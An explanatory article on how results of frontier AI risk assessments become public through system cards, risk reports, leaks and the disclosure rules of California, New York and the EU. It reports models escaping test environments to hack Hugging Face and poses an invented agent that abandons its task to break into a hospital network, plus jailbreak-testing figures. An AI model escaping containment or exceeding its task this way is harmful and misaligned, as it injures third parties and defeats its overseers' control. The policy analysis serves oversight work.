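# Scheduled Disclosure and Leaks of Frontier AI Risk Assessments

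## What a frontier AI risk assessment contains and how it becomes public

A frontier AI risk assessment is a judgement of how much harm a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) could cause. The judgement is based partly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. It also depends on the safeguards around the model and on who will use it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of this work. Governments do some of it too, including through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

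The public learns the results of frontier AI risk assessments mostly from documents that developers publish. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report gives a developer's assessment of the risk from its models and comes out periodically, not only at a release. Both are forms of scheduled disclosure, which is publication at a time set in advance by a date, an interval or an event such as a launch. Other results come out through a leak, which is the release of non-public information without the holder's authorisation, by accident or on purpose. Scheduled disclosures and leaks may each reveal only part of an assessment.

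### From a threat scenario to a decision

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do what with the model's help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting model tests, gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The same test score would mean something different if the scenario involved a state laboratory.

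The developer then picks tests relevant to the scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers, describes the usual options. The easiest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is no more capable, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, testers can test for a skill that experts believe novices lack and would need for a real attack, such as laboratory technique. They can also simulate a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model, which takes more work but gives more direct evidence.

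A model may score low on a test only because the testers made too little effort to draw out its best performance. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and testers do it by rewriting prompts, giving the model tools, building software that lets it work in a loop, and letting it run for longer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes matching the effort to the attacker in the scenario. Testers would use simple jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) for a beginner, and retraining or custom software for an expert. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found commitments to full elicitation in seven of twelve company policies.

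Testers ideally run the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them helps estimate what an attacker could do after defeating them, and testing with them helps assess what they achieve.

The developer compares the results with a threshold, such as the "High" or "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them even during development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had not established that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level, but could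 not rule it out and was therefore pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

An evaluation measures what a model can do, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that this cannot by itself express risk. Someone still has to judge how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them the safeguards would stop, and how much damage the rest would do.

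### An invented cyber evaluation

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model called Osprey. The developer considers a threat scenario in which a criminal group with ordinary IT skills, $5,000 and one employee's password tries to take control of a mid-sized company's whole network. To test this, it builds a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with no security staff watching it. Before testing, it sets a threshold of 20%. If Osprey, with its safeguards off, takes over the network in at least that share of runs, the developer will not release it without stronger protections.

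| Condition (all invented) | Token cap per run | Runs | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 2 million | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Safeguards off | 50 million | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Safeguards on, plain requests | 50 million | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Safeguards on, after two weeks of jailbreak attempts | 50 million | 20 | 3 (15%) |

Osprey crosses the line at the larger cap. The developer spends another month on the safeguards and then releases the model to vetted customers only. Someone could now honestly give a reporter any of four figures for how often Osprey takes over the network: 5%, 30%, 15% or 0% of attempts.

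The gap between 5% and 30% comes from the cap on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Using more tokens lets the model work longer but costs more. The gap is based on a real study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, conducted with the security firm Irregular, which found that success rates rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget. AISI gave a rise from 5% to 30% between these same two caps as an example of a shift that could push a model over a threshold. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so if Osprey follows this pattern, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points and Osprey reaches 20% at roughly 14 million tokens. A developer would expect the model to pass with a score of about 17.5% if it stopped its runs at 10 million tokens, but to fail with about 23% if it stopped them at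 20 million.

This is why AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. One AISI test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. METR (2026) likewise considers a score at one fixed level of spending unsatisfactory if returns have not levelled off. On a health benchmark, however, every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget.

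Extra tokens cost money but take no skill, which matters for a scenario about unskilled criminals. In a paper on two of its ranges, AISI found that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. Suppose an Osprey run at the 50-million cap costs $10, about what AISI paid on average at that cap. Twenty runs would then cost $200 and produce six takeovers at about $33 each, which the group can afford.

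But twenty runs are too few for the developer to say confidently whether Osprey is above or below its 20% threshold at either cap. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 52% for 6 successes in 20, and about 1% to 24% for 1 in 20, so both include 20%. Readers can't see this uncertainty if they are given only the percentages.

The zero comes from testers asking plainly and the model refusing. Developers also report tougher tests. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can rephrase and try again, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how many attackers are stopped.

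Results also depend on the exact version of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the Anthropic model completed The Last Ones range in 3 of 10 attempts. The next month, AISI reported that a later version under the same name completed it in 6 of 10. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

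McCaslin and colleagues turn needs like these into 28 reporting criteria, including the model version, the safeguards in place, the resource limits, the number of runs and a human comparison. They also ask whether the developer set its threshold before or after seeing the results. A developer that set its threshold at 20% after seeing Osprey score 5% would deserve less trust than one that set it beforehand.

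Published results often lack this kind of detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. These figures cover benchmarks of every sort, so they describe the field as a whole rather than system cards in particular. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that in system cards, developers often mention outside testers only in general terms and say little about their methods. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

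### Routes to the public

Suppose Osprey's system card includes only the zero, and an employee sends a reporter a slide with the 30% on it. Both figures are true, but the official one is selective, and the leaked one will mislead readers about the product on sale if the reporter omits that safeguards were off. Readers can infer very little about a disclosure's accuracy from whether it was authorised. A leak can also be wrong, for example if it comes from an abandoned draft or one person's memory of a chart.

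Official reports are often selective for good reasons. Some true information is an information hazard, meaning that its spread helps someone do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sorts biological test results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that stay private. Publishers also redact documents, removing passages before they publish or share them. A reader cannot tell whether a redaction is harmless or serves the publisher's interests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the missing details to an independent body and publish its statement about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside four companies, says at the start that, except where noted, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. This assurance helps, but *Embedded Assessments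 for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

A scheduled report is the most predictable way for a risk assessment to become public. The developer or agency chooses what to include, subject to any legal duties, and publishes the report on a set date or at the model's launch. A voluntary announcement has no set date. OpenAI published its August post about Astra the day after it reached its conclusion and before it released the model, but the post contained no test scores.

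A confidential report to a government may never reach the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that under its policy, Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical capability that poses a serious unmitigated risk, but does not commit to publishing evaluation reports. Governments can also classify results whose disclosure could harm national security, which legally restricts access to people with clearance. The US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities and so count as covered frontier models.

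Accidental exposure happens when someone leaves a file or page where outsiders can find it. In a trivial example on AISI's website, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) links the words "National Cyber Security Centre" to what looks like a draft of the post in a government document store, and the address reveals the file's name. Because nobody chooses what gets exposed by accident, it can be more candid than a press release but also much less useful.

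In an anonymous briefing, an insider talks to a reporter who knows their name but doesn't publish it. Readers have to rely on the reporter's checking, and they often get a description of the results rather than the results themselves. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, an outside body or the public. Some whistleblowers give their names and bring documents, so others can question them and examine the evidence. When a whistleblower goes to a regulator, the public may not learn what was reported for months.

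Freedom-of-information laws let people request records from public bodies. They generally cover a company's material only once an agency holds it, and agencies can withhold classified records and trade secrets. NIST (2026) warns people commenting on its draft guidance that these laws may require it to release their comments, and asks them to leave out proprietary information.

### Six questions for comparing disclosures

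Because the routes differ in so many ways, six questions compare them better than "official or leaked?" does. AISI's post of 1 December 2026 is an example to apply them to. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

1. Who chose what came out? Here AISI did, writing about a company's models. OpenAI has its own interest in how such results look, and AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that was not yet on sale.

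2. Did it come out before the decisions it bears on? Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November and the model's launch to about two weeks before the article of 2 December. The public therefore saw the numbers too late to argue about the launch, though in time to think about its own defences.

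3. Did it give methods and numbers? It did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, and AISI published a technical report alongside.

4. Could outsiders check it? Only in part. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, but an ordinary reader cannot rerun the test on a model with its safeguards off.

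5. Did anyone correct the errors, and did people notice the corrections? A setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) tells its readers in the first paragraph. Caveats don't always travel that well. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is the fastest run, about a third of the median.

6. What could anyone do with it? The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, and someone who runs a network can act on that. It is much harder to think of anything a reader could do after hearing from an unnamed insider that some unnamed model is frightening.

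## Laws that set dates for disclosure

Until 2026, frontier developers published system cards mostly because they had promised to. They had told the Biden White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, but arguably not that they would do so on the day of release. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card.

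California, New York and the European Union have laws that set dates for disclosure. These laws can require a report when a model is released, on a set calendar date, or after a serious incident. Most of what the public learns comes from the release reports, while calendar and incident reports go mainly to officials.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

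A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers write their own frameworks but must follow them, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

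A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Giving a model to the company's own staff or to an outside tester doesn't count as a release.

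Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling OES in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow:

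- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk.

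Incident reports are confidential too. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The justification can help readers tell a harmless redaction from a self-serving one, but the developer writes it, and the law provides no routine check of it against the unredacted text.

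Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they miss a report, break their own framework or make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

### New York's RAISE Act

The original RAISE Act bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

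Much of the final version of New York's RAISE Act copies California's SB 53. The redaction rules and the definition of a critical safety incident match, and the required frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the frameworks and reports identical, but the New York bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and SB 53 does not.

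The biggest difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which arguably gives a company more room to investigate before the 15 days begin.

New York also gives its regulator more power. Reports on internal use are due quarterly unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule, and the office can consider adding publication requirements by regulation. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028.

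### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules cover more models and require much more detailed disclosure, but mainly to officials. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies can follow a Code of Practice to meet their duties under the Act. The Code is optional (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and its stated objectives say that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (reproduced in Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025).

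Under the Code's safety chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*), a company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The company has to justify why the risks are acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. The report includes all relevant evaluation results, a comparison of the risks with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully elicited, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay.

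For its most capable models on the market, the company also updates the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. It must update sooner if something, such as a serious incident or near miss, materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

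The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

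The AI Office receives Model Reports with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and companies may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no deadline for this summary and doesn't require companies to explain what they removed. It therefore requires less disclosure to the public than SB 53 does, although the AI Office gets far more than OES does.

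Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

### One model under all three regimes

Suppose Osprey, the invented model from the previous section, belongs to a large developer that has signed the Code and has customers in New York and the EU. The developer's staff start using the model in January 2027, and vetted customers get it in June. This limited launch still counts as a release under California and New York law, because outside parties can use the model.

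In September the developer discovers that an Osprey agent working for a New York customer abandoned its task and broke into a hospital network in Lyon. The break-in caused an outage that delayed an operation and injured a patient. The hospital has already recovered, so the 24-hour rules for imminent danger don't apply.

| Date and event (all invented) | California's OES | New York's office | EU AI Office | Public |
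|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026: developer plans Osprey's training | Nothing | Nothing; law not yet in force | Notice that Osprey will pass 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| 11 January 2027: staff start using Osprey | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 31 March: quarterly reports | Summary of any internal-use assessment | Same summary | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 June: release to vetted customers | The public report | The public report | Model Report, or an interim one with the rest by 28 June | Transparency report |
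| 13 September: developer discovers the break-in | Incident report by 28 September | Incident report by 16 September | Initial report by 18 September, then updates | Nothing required |
| 7 December: six months after release | Nothing new | Nothing new | Updated Model Report, if not already sent | Perhaps a summary of the update |
| 1 January 2028: annual state reports | Sends lawmakers anonymised information | Sends lawmakers anonymised information | Nothing new | At most, the anonymised information |

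The AI Office's notice in the first row comes from Article 52 of the AI Act, which gives companies two weeks to tell the Commission once they know a model will pass the threshold. The Office may also get hints about Osprey from Model Reports on the developer's older models, since those reports describe at a high level how the company's next models may differ.

At release, the AI Office should see all four of Osprey's takeover rates, from 0% to 30%. The public gets a summary, and SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed it has to be. If the developer published only the 0% rate, it would risk breaking the ban on materially misleading statements, but a vague sentence about having added safeguards might well be enough to comply.

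The public could wait 110 days for official word of the break-in, and even then the annual reports wouldn't identify Osprey. If the state offices hadn't finished reviewing the incident by January, the wait could be a year longer. If the outage had caused $20 million in damage but hurt nobody, the developer probably wouldn't have had to report the incident to California or New York, though the EU's five-day deadline would still apply.

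### The first year of compliance

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. In its account, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic verification, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

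The main compliance dispute so far started outside government in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a framework in May that commits it to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

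OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but that would be only a partial defence, because SB 53 also requires a summary of the framework's assessments and their results at release. The accusation looks fairly strong on the reported facts, though only a court could settle it. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. Mandatory publication was useful here because it let an outside group find the gap by comparing two public documents.

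An earlier incident exposed a larger gap in SB 53. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed its own case voluntarily. The state considered the hack below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify as reportable only if the model deceived its developer and demonstrably raised catastrophic risk.

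OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. The company wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The EU's rules may not have covered the hack either. The Code treats cyberattacks as reportable and applies throughout a model's life, but Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

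California can still investigate what companies had no duty to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. The state can use a subpoena to obtain facts, but the public won't necessarily see them.

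### Release dates or calendar dates

Osprey's developer used the model for 147 days before it had to tell the public anything about it. This delay is the main argument for calendar reports. During such a delay, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could break out, as OpenAI's models did. A company that keeps its best model in-house indefinitely never has to publish a release report on it. With quarterly reports, the wait is at most about three months and averages about six weeks if internal use is equally likely to start on any day.

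Reports due on set dates may also be better written than those due at launch. Launches are hectic, and staff will be under pressure to finish a report quickly if its absence can delay a product. Requirements that apply only at release also give companies a reason not to release powerful models, and outsiders know least about unreleased models.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly filings could become bureaucratic "sludge", because companies must file even when nothing has changed. This is a fair worry, particularly if nobody at OES has time to read the filings. But a company could report in a paragraph that nothing has changed, and the EU already waives updates for unchanged models. The filings may instead contain too little, because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal use, and a company that hasn't done a new assessment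 may have little to send.

Timing is a more serious objection. If Osprey's developer reported only at the end of each quarter, customers would have the model for 23 days before its report came out. If Osprey had launched on 1 July, they would have waited three months. A release deadline also gives the company a strong incentive to finish the report, since it can't lawfully launch without one. These are good reasons to keep release reports, but not to reject calendar reports.

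Reports on unreleased models could also tip off competitors and thieves. California and New York avoid this by keeping the quarterly summaries secret, but then the public never sees them. A less drastic option would be to publish a redacted version three or six months later, when the company will often have released the model. Some developers already publish periodic risk reports voluntarily, so this may be workable.

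The hardest objection to quarterly reports is that models can change too quickly for them. A quarterly report is a useful warning only if last quarter's assessment still roughly fits this quarter's models, or if the safeguards have enough margin to cover the difference. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a new generation of models can arrive within a single quarter. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Transformer, wants companies to disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them. A law could require a report before staff start using a model, but this would bring back the rush, and internal use often has no clear first day because companies train, test and use models at the same time. Requiring an extra report when a model crosses a capability threshold may be more practical, since the frameworks already have to define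 those thresholds.

A quarterly summary probably wouldn't have revealed the Hugging Face hack promptly either. Prompt disclosure would have required an incident-reporting rule that set a deadline of days and covered break-ins even when nobody was hurt.

### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 is in force, and its first annual state reports are due on 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. The EU's duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

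The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS, while building its own partly classified testing programme. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but an act of Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues still described federal policy as something California's experience could inform.

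The state laws also allow New York and California to let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least about as strict. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time. California would not, so OES might not learn of incidents that developers must now report to it.

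## Company risk reports and outside reviewers

The new laws set deadlines, but developers still decide most of what a report contains. Some now publish more than the law requires. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside reviewers work inside their companies. These arrangements are voluntary, and developers have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises.

### Late and missing system cards

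Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card (Google's name for a system card) on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But a model can do the same harm whether or not its developer calls it experimental, and people were already using this one before the card came out.

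OpenAI had similarly released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, before publishing its system card. Subscribers to the company's most expensive plan got the agent on 2 February 2025, and the card followed on 25 February. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, but the evidence for it would normally be in a system card.

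*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies rarely evaluated a model both with and without its safeguards, and even cards that came out on time often had this gap. Either result can mislead by itself, as with Osprey's 30% and 0%.

Outside testers also had little time to test models before launch. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and that AISI got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before Anthropic released the model. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. A tester who finds something worrying on the sixth day has little time to confirm it, let alone wait for a fix and test again.

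A large developer that publishes its report weeks after a release now violates California's SB 53, and calling the release experimental probably wouldn't change that. Unlike SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice calls for a comparison with and without safeguards, but the public may never see that comparison.

### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic has made the most detailed promise to report at regular intervals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report is to describe Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

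A report covers every model Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. It deals with four threats: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, and models that automate research and development. For each threat, Anthropic sets out its evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic also has to explain why the benefits justify the risks, and report noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from how it had described them.

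A retrospective report can reveal failures that a launch-day document can't include. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". Earlier readers had therefore relied on a rating that was too favourable.

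The four threats do not include cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd but grants the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. A report of this kind might not include Osprey's takeover rates.

Anthropic has so far met its six-month deadline for risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first report came out with version 3.0 of the policy. That version took effect on 24 February 2026. The second report followed on 14 August, ten days early, and the next is due by 14 February 2027.

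The company can also change the deadline. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days past the three-month interval it had promised. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the delay had allowed better elicitation and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The argument is reasonable, and the three-day delay did little harm, but a regulator would have been better placed to judge the argument than the company that had missed the deadline. Anthropic has revised the current policy four times since February.

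Six months is a long time if staff are already using a more dangerous model. Anthropic therefore promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. If a model met this test and the company made its determination promptly, a wait like Osprey's 147 days could fall to about a month.

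The public gets the most heavily redacted version of each report. Anthropic can remove trade secrets, personal details, information that would help someone do harm, and anything a law or contract requires it to withhold. It promises to disclose each redaction and to try to justify it briefly. The full report goes to the board, at least 200 employees, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Other regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. With that many readers, someone would probably notice if the public version flatly contradicted the full text, and might tell a reporter.

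A full outside review is required only if Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging the company's conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports anyway.

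### Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research

If AI speeds up AI research enough, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic considers its research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI starts making two years' progress in one for reasons plausibly linked to automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain would be 81-fold. Doubling research effort wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress, because later discoveries may be harder to make.

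In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the rating, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field supported it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published a second review covering the anticipated changes.

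By August the claim had become harder to defend. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It reported that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence about speed, since writing code may not be what limits the pace of research. Anthropic's best task-based tests also no longer helped much, because the models had reached the top of the scale.

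*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the August report, which METR also read, differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. If that indicator measured progress in the policy's sense, the 81-fold gain in the example would become about 76-fold, a difference probably well within the error of any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

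Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, so it wasn't false. But a reader could easily have assumed a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, and had no reason to think the company was almost at its own threshold. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, since concluding that it had crossed the threshold could have made outside review required.

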